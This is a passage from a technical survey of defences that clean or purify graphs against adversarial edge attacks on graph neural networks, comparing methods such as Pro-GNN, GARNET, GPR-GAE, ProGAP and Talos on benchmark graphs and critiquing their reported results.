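The older filters did worse on every graph than a model that ignored the edges. Pro-GNN did better than that model, so its learned graph still contained useful information. On the clean Cora graph, Pro-GNN reached 83.0% accuracy, against 83.5% for the GCN and 80.6% for GCN-SVD. GCN-SVD lost much less accuracy here than Zhang and Ma found, probably because Jin and colleagues used validation data to choose its rank from values up to 200.

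The feature term matters most under heavy attack. Removing it cut Pro-GNN's accuracy on Cora from 69.7% to 56.5% when a quarter of the edges were changed, but raised accuracy slightly when 5% were changed. When Jin and colleagues tested the terms one at a time, the nuclear norm helped most. The classification term's benefit disappeared as the attack grew.

On Cora under Metattack, Jin and colleagues also compared joint learning with a version that first cleans the graph and then trains the GCN.

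| Edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean first, then train | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| Learn both together | 83.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 69.7% |

Cleaning the graph before training lowered accuracy by almost ten points when there was no attack. Joint learning avoided this loss, but its advantage disappeared by the time the attack reached 20% of the edges. The labels therefore seem to help mainly by protecting useful edges, while the resistance to heavy attacks seems to come from the other terms.

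If α and λ are too large, the best solution is a graph with no edges. Deng and colleagues also found Pro-GNN's accuracy very sensitive to its settings. These results come from attacks that were not designed against the defence, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found it difficult to design an attack specifically against Pro-GNN.

### Why Pro-GNN is slow

GCN-SVD needs only one partial decomposition, but Pro-GNN changes S in every round and has to decompose it again. The shrinkage also fills S with small nonzero numbers, so sparse matrix operations no longer save time. The time for a full decomposition grows with N³, so each one takes about 500 times as long on Pubmed as on Cora, which has about an eighth as many nodes.

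Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, timed Pro-GNN over 1,000 rounds of training. It took 18.6 hours on Cora and 2.1 hours on PoliticalBlogs, which has half as many nodes. That is a nearly ninefold difference, close to the eightfold difference the N³ rule predicts. Deng and colleagues estimated that ten runs on Pubmed would take 30 days, and switched to a truncated decomposition on the advice of Pro-GNN's developers.

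### ELR-GNN learns only the singular vectors

Alchihabi and colleagues kept the joint learning but reduced the number of values to learn. Their method, ELR-GNN, computes the d largest singular values of A and their vectors once. It then builds the graph as

A_d = U S_d Uᵀ

where S_d is the diagonal matrix of the singular values and U has one row of d numbers per node. The singular values stay fixed, on the assumption that attacks hardly affect the largest ones. Training adjusts U, which starts from the singular vectors. For Cora with d = 50, U has about 124,000 entries, compared with 6.2 million in Pro-GNN's S.

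ELR-GNN sets all entries of A_d below a threshold to zero, scales the result by degree and passes it to a GCN. It trains the GCN and U alternately, without further decomposition. The loss for U combines the classification error, the distance from the observed graph and a penalty on large values.

The table compares accuracy and total running time after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The Pro-GNN accuracies match those of Jin and colleagues.

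| Graph | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | ELR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 49.7%, 65 s | 69.7%, 67,050 s | 76.7%, 119 s |
| Citeseer | 64.8%, 62 s | 68.9%, 43,895 s | 73.2%, 89 s |
| PoliticalBlogs | 52.0%, 22 s | 63.1%, 7,602 s | 76.7%, 52 s |

ELR-GNN took roughly twice as long as GCN-SVD and was 8 to 27 percentage points more accurate. However, it was almost three points less accurate than the GCN on the clean Cora graph, and on PoliticalBlogs with 15% of the edges changed it reached 80.4%, compared with 86.0% for Pro-GNN.

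The term that keeps the learned graph close to the observed one was essential. Without it, accuracy on PoliticalBlogs under the strongest attack fell from 76.7% to 52.2%, the same as GCN-SVD. Starting U from random values instead of the singular vectors gave 50.2%. Setting the pruning threshold to zero lowered accuracy by less than one point.

In their formula for A_d, Alchihabi and colleagues assume that the left and right singular vectors of a symmetric matrix are the same, which is not true for negative eigenvalues. For a star with n outer nodes and d = 2, the formula gives the hub no links to the outer nodes and instead links the outer nodes to one another with a weight of 1/√n. Training may correct this, but an implementation can avoid the problem by keeping the signs of the eigenvalues.

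The largest graph Alchihabi and colleagues tested was Cora, with 2,485 nodes. As described, the method must compute all N² entries of A_d before pruning the small ones, so memory may limit it on large graphs.

### GARNET builds a new sparse graph

GARNET, the method of Deng and colleagues, avoids the dense matrix entirely. It uses the leading components to give every node a position, then links nodes that are close together:

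1. Compute the r largest eigenvalues of the degree-scaled adjacency matrix and their eigenvectors. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. The r values for a node are its coordinates, called its spectral embedding.
2. Link each node to its k nearest neighbours in this space, using a fast approximate search.
3. Delete the less important of these new edges.
4. Train any GNN on the result.

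To rank the edges in step 3, GARNET computes a second embedding from the new graph. For each edge, it divides the squared distance between the endpoints in the second embedding by their squared distance in the first, then deletes edges with a low ratio. Roughly, the ratio is high when the endpoints are close in the first embedding but few other paths connect them in the new graph. A simpler version deletes edges whose endpoints are too far apart in the first embedding.

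The new graph can have a much higher rank than r, because r only limits the number of coordinates. This is how GARNET restores detail that a rank-50 matrix loses. It can also add back an edge that an attacker deleted, since it considers pairs that the observed graph does not link. Unlike Pro-GNN, it builds the graph without using the labels or the GCN's errors.

Deng and colleagues support step 2 with a proof that the squared distances between linked nodes add up to at most r/4. The proof leaves out a scaling by node degree, so this bound is too strict. If every node has degree d, the correct limit is rd/4. The idea still holds, because linked nodes are closer on average than random pairs.

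The table shows accuracy with a GCN after Nettack had made five changes per target or Metattack had changed 20% of the edges.

| Graph | Attack | No defence | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Nettack | 55.7% | 60.3% | 65.4% | 67.0% |
| Cora | Metattack | 56.3% | 62.4% | 72.3% | 73.9% |
| Pubmed | Nettack | 66.7% | 79.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |
| Pubmed | Metattack | 77.2% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

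GARNET's lead over Pro-GNN on Cora is about the size of the variation between runs. Its lead over GCN-SVD is clearer, and it also outperformed GCN-SVD on the clean Cora test set (79.6% against 73.9%).

GARNET's main advantage is that it scales to large graphs. On the smaller graphs, it ran up to 14.7 times faster than the earlier low-rank defences. It took 40 minutes on ogbn-arXiv and four hours on the full ogbn-products graph, which has 2.4 million nodes. GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN ran out of memory on both, and GNNGuard took about three times as long as GARNET. After a scalable attack from Geisler and colleagues changed half the edges of ogbn-arXiv, GARNET reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GNNGuard and 39.1% for the undefended GCN.

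GARNET still depends on the leading components staying stable. Deng and colleagues tested this on Cora with LowBlow, the attack on large singular values, using GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much to weight neighbours at each distance. Accuracy was 74.8% without a defence, 26.0% with GCN-SVD's truncation, 69.9% with Pro-GNN and 77.7% with GARNET. However, LowBlow does not account for GARNET's neighbour search, which Deng and colleagues did not attack directly because gradients cannot pass through it.

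### A purifier trained on random damage

Pro-GNN, ELR-GNN and GARNET all work from a single graph that someone may already have attacked, and their designers decided in advance what a clean graph looks like. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) instead trains a separate model, a purifier named GPR-GAE, on examples of damaged graphs.

GPR-GAE trains on a clean graph without labels. Each training round damages a copy of the graph by adding 1.5 times the original number of edges at random, hiding a fifth of all the resulting edges, and giving the rest random weights. GPR-GAE then learns to score original edges high and added ones low. Because the damage is random, training does not require an attack algorithm.

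To score an edge, GPR-GAE describes each endpoint with eight filters. One uses only the node's own features, and the others combine information from nodes up to seven links away. Each filter learns a weight for each distance, and the weights can be negative, so a filter can contrast a node with its immediate neighbours instead of averaging them together. A small neural network turns the two descriptions into a score between 0 and 1.

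At test time, GPR-GAE replaces the edge weights with its scores and runs again on the reweighted graph. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if the weights hardly change. It then passes the final weights to the classifier without applying a cut-off. Its running time is proportional to the number of edges, which suggests that GPR-GAE scores only existing edges and cannot restore deleted ones.

Lee and Park prove that the weights converge if the purifier always brings two nearby graphs closer together. In tests with random edges, one round reduced the distance between two graphs to at most 46% of its previous value. This supports the assumption for random damage, but not for edges chosen by an attacker. Even if the weights converge, the result is not necessarily the clean graph.

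The first test used transfer attacks computed on an undefended GCN with PRBCD, a version of PGD that saves memory by considering a random selection of node pairs at a time. The budget was half the number of edges at the attacked nodes, where the number of edges is taken as half the sum of those nodes' degrees.

| Method | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked | ogbn-arXiv, clean | ogbn-arXiv, attacked |
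|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5% | 25.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 33.1% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 69.8% | 40.6% | 74.3% | 36.0% | 67.6% | 35.0% |
| GCN-SVD | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| GPR-GAE | 71.2% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 72.0% | 69.1% | 42.3% |

GPR-GAE had the highest accuracy under attack and lost little on the clean graphs. The gain on ogbn-arXiv was much smaller than on the other two datasets.

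Lee and Park also ran adaptive attacks in which the attacker knew both the purifier and the classifier. Every step of GPR-GAE is differentiable, so PRBCD could compute gradients through the whole process. They tried eight loss functions and used the one that most harmed their defence. On Cora, with the same relative budget, a GCN's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.3% with GPR-GAE and to 29.3% without it. The best competing defence, a GPRGNN trained on attacked graphs, reached 48.5%.

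Lee and Park did not run adaptive attacks on ogbn-arXiv because the gradients needed too much memory. They suggest this could count as an advantage of the defence, but it only means that they could not run this particular attack on their hardware.

All of these were evasion attacks. GPR-GAE needs a clean graph to train on. If an attacker has already poisoned that graph, GPR-GAE will learn to treat the false edges as genuine. It therefore does not replace GCN-SVD or Pro-GNN for a defender who has only one graph, which may already be poisoned.

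### ProGAP reuses a purifier on other graphs

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ProGAP, which trains an edge detector once on a large source graph and then adapts it to the graph that needs protection. This is meant to avoid training a new purifier for every graph.

For the source they used Pubmed or one of two networks of Amazon products, Computers and Photo. They attacked the source graph with PGD and trained the detector to separate its original edges from those the attack had added. The detector combines two scores. One comes from a GCN and the endpoints' features, and the other is the cosine similarity of those features. A learned weight balances the two. (The paper calls the first score the probability that an edge is adversarial, but the training labels and the deletion rule only make sense if a high score means a genuine edge.)

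On the new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector's weights fixed and learns two "prompts", vectors that it adds to the features of certain nodes before scoring the edges. One prompt goes to nodes whose neighbours mostly have few links, and the other to nodes whose neighbours mostly differ from the nodes around them. ProGAP deletes every edge that scores below a threshold and trains a classifier on the remaining graph. It also uses the classification error to adjust the prompts, so the labels influence which edges it keeps. To get more labels, ProGAP adds confident predictions from a network that ignores the edges.

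The results below are for poisoning with Metattack. They use the detector from Photo, so each target is a different kind of graph from the source.

| Graph | Edges changed | GCN-SVD | GPR-GAE | ProGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | None | 77.8% | 66.1% | 77.5% |
| | 25% | 63.9% | 65.4% | 74.7% |
| | 50% | 44.1% | 65.2% | 73.3% |
| Citeseer | None | 68.6% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| | 25% | 61.5% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
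| | 50% | 52.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Pubmed | None | 84.7% | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| | 25% | 82.6% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| | 50% | 81.2% | 81.3% | 82.0% |

ProGAP was far ahead of GCN-SVD on the attacked Cora and Citeseer graphs but only about one point ahead on Pubmed. Across three attacks and four graphs, at least one of its three versions had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 attacked cases, but none did on the clean graphs. A defender would have to pick the source graph in advance, so a single version's accuracy is more informative than the best of three.

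The comparison is also unfavourable to GPR-GAE, which Lee and Park designed for evasion attacks. GPR-GAE reaches 66% accuracy on clean Cora, well below the 79% in their own tests, and its accuracy barely changes as the attack grows.

ProGAP took 10 seconds on Pubmed, compared with 53 for GPR-GAE and 170 for GCN-SVD. On Cora, ProGAP and GCN-SVD both took about four seconds. The defender needs to train the detector on the source graph only once.

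Most of the benefit comes from the detector rather than the prompts. With Pubmed as the source and a quarter of Cora's edges changed, accuracy was 77.4% for the full method, 62.8% without the GCN-based score and 65.7% without the similarity score. Removing either prompt lowered accuracy by only two to three points.

Xue and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks by an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, the prompts and the classifier. In the evasion version, ProGAP reached 71.5% on Cora and 66.0% on Citeseer, compared with 56.8% and 45.7% for GCN-SVD. They do not state the attack budget, and they left GPR-GAE out of the comparison. The test on Pubmed was too weak to be informative, since even the undefended GCN lost less than two points. ProGAP may also look more robust than it is because its hard deletion threshold blocks gradients, as GNNGuard's code does.

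## Checking whether the graph suits the filter

A filter can lower accuracy even when nobody has attacked the graph. GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard rely on linked nodes having similar features, and GCN-SVD relies on a few broad patterns in the graph being enough to tell the classes apart. A defender can check both conditions using only the graph, the features and the training and validation labels.

### Measuring homophily

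A homophily score, such as the 0.80 for Cora-ML or the 0.74 for Citeseer, means little without a baseline, because some edges would join nodes of the same class by chance. If edges ignored the classes, the expected share would be

q₁² + q₂² + … + q_C²

where C is the number of classes and q_c is the share of all edge ends that belong to class c. With classes of equal size, this is 1/C. The table sets this baseline beside the homophily scores that Deng and colleagues report for their test graphs.

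| Graph | Classes | Homophily | 1/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| ogbn-arXiv | 40 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| ogbn-products | 47 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Chameleon | 5 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Squirrel | 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages on those two topics, with pages classed by how much traffic they receive. A link between two pages is almost no help in predicting whether they belong to the same class.

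In practice, the defender knows only some of the labels. If 10% of the nodes have labels, only about 1% of the edges have a label at both ends. On Cora that is about 50 edges, so the homophily estimate has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a graph like Cora from one like Squirrel, but not to detect a small change. Filling in the missing labels with a GCN's predictions would probably make homophily look too high, because the GCN averages over neighbours and so tends to give linked nodes the same class. Predictions from a model that ignores the edges avoid this problem.

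An attack also changes the homophily score. If an attacker adds 20% more edges to Cora, all between different classes, homophily falls from 0.80 to 0.67. The clean ogbn-arXiv graph has a similar score, so you can't tell from a moderate score alone whether someone has tampered with a graph.

### When similarities overlap

A similarity filter compares node features rather than classes, so high homophily alone does not make a graph suitable for it. The defender should compute the feature similarity of the two nodes on every edge where both labels are known, then compare the values for same-class and cross-class edges. The more the two sets of values overlap, the greater the number of useful edges a threshold will delete.

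Suppose a graph has 1,000 genuine edges, of which 800 join nodes of the same class, and an attacker adds 250 false ones. A threshold deletes 20% of the same-class edges, 60% of the genuine cross-class edges and 70% of the false edges.

| Edges | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, same class | 160 | 640 |
| Genuine, different classes | 120 | 80 |
| False | 175 | 75 |

Under attack, the filter raises homophily from 64% to about 80%, its value before the attack. Without an attack, the same threshold deletes 280 genuine edges, more than half of which join nodes of the same class. If same-class and cross-class edges had the same distribution of similarities, the threshold would delete equal shares of both, so the graph would lose edges and its homophily would stay the same.

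The overlap in this example is realistic. The threshold deletes 70% of the false edges and 28% of the genuine ones, a difference of 42 percentage points. *Talos* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest difference that any threshold on Jaccard similarity could achieve after PGD had changed 25% of the edges: 46 points on Cora, 39 on Amazon Photo and 38 on Amazon Computers.

They also compared histograms of the similarities. On Cora, the histogram of the false edges lay entirely inside that of the genuine ones, so there were at least as many genuine edges as false ones at every level of similarity. Any threshold would therefore have deleted at least as many genuine edges as false ones. Such a filter can still help if the false edges it deletes do more harm than the genuine ones do good, but losing genuine edges does some harm on every graph.

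### Judging similarity over several links

Li and colleagues propose a defence, Talos, to reduce this overlap by comparing the surroundings of two nodes as well as the nodes themselves. Simply applying the Jaccard rule at longer distances would delete too much. With a threshold of 0.01, Cora has 548 dissimilar pairs of linked nodes but 44,799 dissimilar pairs that are three links apart.

Talos instead gives the whole graph a homophily index:

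Hom = Σₖ αᵏ Σᵢⱼ (Aᵏ)ᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ

Here (Aᵏ)ᵢⱼ is the number of walks of k steps between nodes i and j, and Jᵢⱼ is their Jaccard similarity. The number α reduces the weight of longer walks. It must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A, or the sum grows without limit. Adding up all the powers of αA gives the matrix M = (I − αA)⁻¹, and removing the edge between nodes u and v lowers the index by about

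2α (MJM)ᵤᵥ = 2α Σᵢⱼ Mᵤᵢ Jᵢⱼ Mⱼᵥ

This sum compares the nodes around u with the nodes around v. Talos deletes the n edges with the smallest sums. It can therefore keep a citation between two papers with no words in common if the papers around them are similar. M counts walks without adjusting for degree, so edges at nodes with few links tend to get low values, and Talos probably deletes more of them.

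The new score separated false edges from genuine ones better than Jaccard similarity did. The largest difference rose to 66 points on Cora, 51 on Photo and 57 on Computers. After Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Photo, accuracy was 57.7% without a defence, 79.7% with GCN-Jaccard and 87.0% with Talos. On Cora, Talos reached 65.3%, slightly less than GNNGuard's 65.8%.

Some of Talos's lead over GCN-Jaccard may come from how it chooses the number of edges to delete. Li and colleagues tuned Talos on validation data but gave GCN-Jaccard a fixed threshold on Photo and Computers, and Gu and colleagues had already found that deleting a set share of edges works much better against strong attacks. Talos's effect on accuracy with clean data is also uncertain. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on the clean Cora graph by 0.4, 1.8 and 3.4 points in three sets of runs.

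The printed formulas for Talos contain two mistakes that matter to anyone implementing it. The algorithm leaves α out of M, and the denominator of the Jaccard formula should be the number of features that at least one of the two nodes has, but it is not. M and J are dense matrices with N² entries, so Talos has the same memory problem as a dense version of GCN-SVD. The largest graph used to test Talos was Pubmed.

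All the test graphs were homophilous, and Talos still relies on nearby nodes being similar. But looking beyond one link is a useful check. In a network that links buyers to sellers, no edge joins two nodes of the same type, yet nodes two links apart always match. A defender who finds low homophily over one link can measure it over two links to check for a regular pattern of this kind, which GCN-Jaccard would destroy.

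### Graphs with missing or weak features

When a graph has no features, as with PoliticalBlogs, the usual substitute is an identity matrix, which gives any two different nodes a similarity of zero. GCN-Jaccard then deletes every edge, and so does the cut-off in GNNGuard's released code. Without edges, the model has no information about the unlabelled nodes, and in Jin and colleagues' tests such a model did little better than guessing. GCN-SVD does not have this problem because it does not filter edges by feature similarity.

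If the nodes have features, training a classifier on the features alone shows how informative they are. If the classifier does no better than guessing, feature similarity is unlikely to identify false edges. If it does almost as well as a GCN, the edges add little, and a filter that deletes too many of them will do limited harm.

In a more demanding test, Deng and colleagues discarded the original edges, linked each node to the nodes with the most similar features and trained a GCN on the new graph. Accuracy on the whole test set was 56.4% on Cora, compared with 81.4% for the original graph, and 78.7% on Pubmed, compared with 87.2%. Jin and colleagues' GCN without edges had reached 62.1% on Cora and 84.1% on Pubmed, so links based only on feature similarity were worse than no links. Feature similarity is therefore a poor reason to add an edge, although it may help a defender judge existing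 ones.

### Classes that depend on fine structure

GCN-SVD works best when each class forms a large, dense group, as in PoliticalBlogs. It is a poor fit when the class depends on a node's position in a small pattern that recurs across the graph.

A "house" is a graph of five nodes, a square with a triangle on top, in which the class of a node is its position (roof, upper corner or lower corner). Its adjacency matrix has four nonzero singular values, the largest of which is 2.48. A graph of 100 separate houses has each of these values 100 times. A rank-10 approximation keeps only ten of the 100 components that share the largest value, and the choice of which ten is arbitrary. Even a rank-100 approximation would keep only one of the four components of each house. Reproducing the graph exactly would require a rank of 400 for just 500 nodes.

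Deng and colleagues set the rank r to about ten times the number of classes, which gives 50 for their small graphs and 500 for the large ones. They argue that the eigenvalues often have a large gap near the number of clusters. This rule makes sense if classes correspond to clusters, but in the graph of houses they do not. A defender can check for this by training with several values of r. If validation accuracy keeps rising as r grows, the classes probably depend on structure that a low rank discards.

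### Comparing accuracy with and without the filter

All these problems should lower accuracy on a clean graph, so the most direct check is to train the same network with and without the filter. The table shows the accuracies that Li and colleagues measured before any attack.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.1% | 80.9% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| Amazon Photo | 93.8% | 93.1% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
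| Amazon Computers | 88.3% | 87.4% | 77.6% | 88.4% |

GNNGuard lost 6.5 points on Cora in these tests but 0.9 points in Zhang and Zitnik's. The difference may come from the code, the settings or the data split. A published figure cannot replace a test with the software and graph that the defender will use.

A single test can also miss a small loss of accuracy, because with 10% of Cora's nodes in the validation set, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.5 points. The defender should repeat the comparison over several splits, using the same splits for both versions. If the graph may already be under attack, the result combines the accuracy the filter gains by countering the attack with the accuracy it loses, so the test works best on an older copy of the graph that the defender trusts.

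### A synthetic test of heterophily

Zhang and Zitnik's structural version of GNNGuard is meant for graphs where linked nodes have dissimilar features. It replaces the node representations with graphlet degree vectors, which count how often a node occupies each position in various small subgraphs. Two nodes are similar if they play similar roles in the graph, whatever their features. The vectors come from the graph rather than the neural network, so this version does not learn new similarities from one layer to the next.

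The test used synthetic graphs made of a cycle with house-shaped subgraphs attached. Each graph had 1,000 nodes, no node features and six classes, defined by the nodes' structural roles. Nettack attacked the target nodes directly. GCN-Jaccard could not run on these graphs because it needs node features.

| Network | No attack | Attacked, no defence | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.834 | 0.385 | 0.595 | 0.715 |
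| GAT | 0.851 | 0.325 | 0.635 | 0.770 |
| GIN | 0.891 | 0.450 | 0.650 | 0.775 |
| JK-Net | 0.889 | 0.425 | 0.640 | 0.735 |
| GraphSAINT | 0.876 | 0.415 | 0.625 | 0.755 |

GNNGuard clearly helped, and beat GCN-SVD by 9.5 to 13.5 points. The 19.2% lead that Zhang and Zitnik report is relative and matches the result for GIN. GCN-SVD also did better than the undefended networks, despite the repeated patterns.

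However, the test favoured GNNGuard. The classes were structural roles, which graphlet vectors measure, so the filter compared nodes on almost the same property that defined their classes. In real data, a class may depend on both features and structure, and nobody knows in advance which kind of similarity matters. Real neighbourhoods are also much less regular than a row of identical houses, where a false edge stands out. An attacker who changes the edges also changes the graphlet vectors, because they are computed from the edges.

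The description of the graphs is also incomplete. A cycle with houses attached by single edges has at most 1.4 edges per node, or 1,400 edges for 1,000 nodes, but Zhang and Zitnik report 3,200.

### Results on Chameleon and Squirrel

Deng and colleagues tested the same defences on two real heterophilous graphs. They used GPRGNN because a GCN performs poorly on such graphs even without an attack. Nettack made five changes per target, and Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack.

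| Graph and attack | No defence | GCN-SVD's truncation | Pro-GNN | GNNGuard | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Nettack | 71.5 / 66.3 | 62.1 / 60.4 | 58.8 / 57.1 | 64.9 / 62.2 | 72.9 / 71.8 |
| Chameleon, Metattack | 61.4 / 53.2 | 47.3 / 45.1 | 48.4 / 46.7 | 58.0 / 49.9 | 61.1 / 60.0 |
| Squirrel, Nettack | 41.4 / 39.5 | 33.0 / 31.2 | 31.8 / 27.3 | 34.2 / 33.4 | 44.9 / 43.6 |
| Squirrel, Metattack | 39.5 / 35.2 | 31.4 / 23.9 | 31.6 / 29.4 | 37.5 / 32.7 | 43.4 / 42.0 |

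Truncation, Pro-GNN and GNNGuard all did worse than no defence, before and after every attack. Deng and colleagues suggest that GNNGuard failed because the attacks had damaged its graphlet vectors. But GNNGuard had already lost two to seven points on the clean graphs, where the vectors were intact, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Its similarity measure probably did not match what makes an edge useful in these graphs. Deng and colleagues attribute truncation's failure to negative edge weights, which interfere with how GPRGNN learns to weight its neighbours.

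The choice of network also matters. With H2GCN, a GNN designed for heterophilous graphs, truncation raised accuracy under attack by one to two points in three of the four cases, but lowered accuracy on the clean graphs by 7 to 23 points. On Squirrel, undefended H2GCN fell from 55.4% to 29.6% under Nettack. With truncation it fell from 32.5% to 31.6%, a small drop mainly because its accuracy was already low. GARNET kept 53.3%.

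GARNET links nodes with similar positions in the graph's leading components and does not require neighbours to share a class. The graphs it built had a homophily of 0.25 for Chameleon and 0.26 for Squirrel, close to the original values. These results make GARNET the best supported of the five options for heterophilous graphs, although its own developers reported them.

### Why a misclassification rate of zero can be a failure

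The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues also includes Chameleon and Squirrel. It reports the share of targets that a model misclassifies after an attack, counting only targets that the same model had classified correctly before. The table shows averages over seven attacks with one edge change per target, first for evasion and then for poisoning.

| Graph | GCN | GNNGuard | GARNET | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
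| Chameleon | 36.9% / 43.8% | 0% / 0% | 13.7% / 26.1% | 1.3% / 12.3% |
| Squirrel | 38.9% / 41.6% | 31.4% / 31.4% | 13.0% / 21.9% | 1.7% / 13.6% |

(RUNG is a GNN with a more robust way of combining neighbours.)

GNNGuard's zero on Chameleon, which looks like a perfect defence, came from deleting every edge in the graph, the genuine ones as well as the attacker's. On Squirrel, which is just as heterophilous, it evidently kept some edges. The homophily score alone would not have predicted this difference, so it is worth counting the edges a filter deletes. The Squirrel figure also needs checking, because its average and spread are identical for evasion and poisoning, which is unlikely for two separate experiments.

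Ngo and colleagues interpret the low rates in two opposite ways. Their main text takes them as evidence that defences are more effective on heterophilous graphs. Their appendix describes the same drop in misclassification, for example from about 19% to 1.5% for RUNG, as a decline in the defence. The rates cannot settle the matter without the models' accuracy before the attack. For targets chosen at random, the share that a model classifies correctly after an attack is roughly

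accuracy before the attack × (1 − misclassification rate)

If a model ignores the edges and is right 40% of the time, its accuracy stays at 40% when the edges are attacked. Its misclassification rate is zero, because the rate counts only the correct answers lost to the attack. A model that starts at 70% and loses a fifth of its correct answers has a higher misclassification rate but is still more accurate, at 56%.

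The appendix also states that GCN-Jaccard collapses on heterophilous graphs. This is plausible, but Ngo and colleagues left GCN-Jaccard out of these tests because of an implementation error, and did not test GCN-SVD.

The choice of attack matters just as much on these graphs. In the evasion tests on Squirrel, Nettack misled the undefended GCN on only 1.9% of the targets, while PRBCD misled it on 69.9%. Nettack was among the strongest attacks on the citation networks, so a defender who tests only with Nettack could wrongly conclude that a heterophilous graph needs no defence. The small losses under Nettack in Deng and colleagues' GPRGNN tests may therefore understate the threat.

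## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most published results for graph cleaning come from transfer attacks. The GCN-SVD paper is one of the few that also tested its own method against an attacker who knows about it.

### LowBlow and the large singular values

LowBlow, the attack by Entezari and colleagues, starts with the edge changes that Nettack would make, written as a matrix δA. It replaces some of the leading singular values and vectors of δA with those of the clean adjacency matrix, then adds the result to the graph. It changes the features in the same way. The attack therefore affects the leading singular components, which GCN-SVD keeps. The table shows the share of target nodes that each model classified correctly, with GCN-SVD at rank 10.

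| Graph | GCN, LowBlow | GCN-SVD, Nettack | GCN-SVD, LowBlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Cora-ML | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| PoliticalBlogs | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

GCN-SVD still did far better than the undefended GCN, but on Citeseer its accuracy was less than half of what it had been under Nettack.

Entezari and colleagues replied that a defender would notice LowBlow because it changes the degrees of the best-connected nodes. The attacked graphs failed a statistical test that compares degree distributions before and after the attack. When they allowed only edge changes that preserve the degree distribution, the attack again affected the small singular values. They concluded that GCN-SVD does stop unnoticeable attacks.

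The evidence for this is thin. By the paper's own description, the test rejects 95% of pairs of samples that come from the same distribution, so failing it is weak evidence that two samples come from different distributions. For the restricted version of the attack, the paper describes a plot of the singular values but gives no accuracy.

Mujkanovic and colleagues raise a different objection, that LowBlow produces a dense matrix of fractional changes, which an attacker limited to adding or removing a few edges could not make. Changes at a single target give δA only two nonzero singular values, so most of what LowBlow swaps in must come from the clean graph. Read literally, the attack adds a second copy of part of the graph's structure. LowBlow therefore shows that GCN-SVD is sensitive to changes in the large components, but it does not establish whether a few real edges could cause such changes.

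They also reject the degree distribution as a test of whether an attack is noticeable. It is one of many properties of a graph and has no clear connection to the class of any particular node. Zügner and Günnemann had found that preserving it barely weakens an attack. A defender who has only the attacked graph also cannot compare its degree distribution with that of the clean graph.

### Seven defences, each with its own attack

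To find out whether other defences had the same problem, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and tested seven of them. They chose the seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited method in its category. Four were GCN-SVD, GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and Pro-GNN. The other three were RobustGCN, which represents nodes as probability distributions; GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data; and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median.

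The attacker in these tests knows the data, the model, its trained weights and every step of the defence, and is limited only in how many edges it may change. The tests used Cora ML and Citeseer, with five random splits into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes.

The budget went up to 15% of all edges for global attacks and twice the target's degree for targeted attacks. The targeted attacks used 120 target nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree ranges between 1 and 25. At each budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks and kept the result of the strongest. They also tried the edge changes that had worked against the other defences. One of their new attacks, Meta-PGD, was often the strongest poisoning attack. It differentiates through training, as Metattack does, but can revise early choices, as PGD can.

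Many defences did badly with their original settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned each one to resist adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way. Tuning did not improve GNNGuard much. They kept GCN-Jaccard's threshold at 0 and GCN-SVD's rank at 50, although Entezari and colleagues had found a rank of 10 best against Nettack. Poor settings are unlikely to explain the results, with the possible exception of GCN-SVD's rank.

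### Measuring what the edges still contribute

A defence can do well at one budget and badly at another. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore summarise each model's results for global attacks in one number, the relative area under the curve:

RAUC = (1/K) ∫₀^b₀ (c(b) − a) db

Here c(b) is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget b, and a is the accuracy of a model that ignores the edges. The integral stops at b₀, the budget at which c(b) falls to a. Beyond that point, the defender would do better to discard the graph. The constant K scales the result so that a model with 100% accuracy throughout scores 1.

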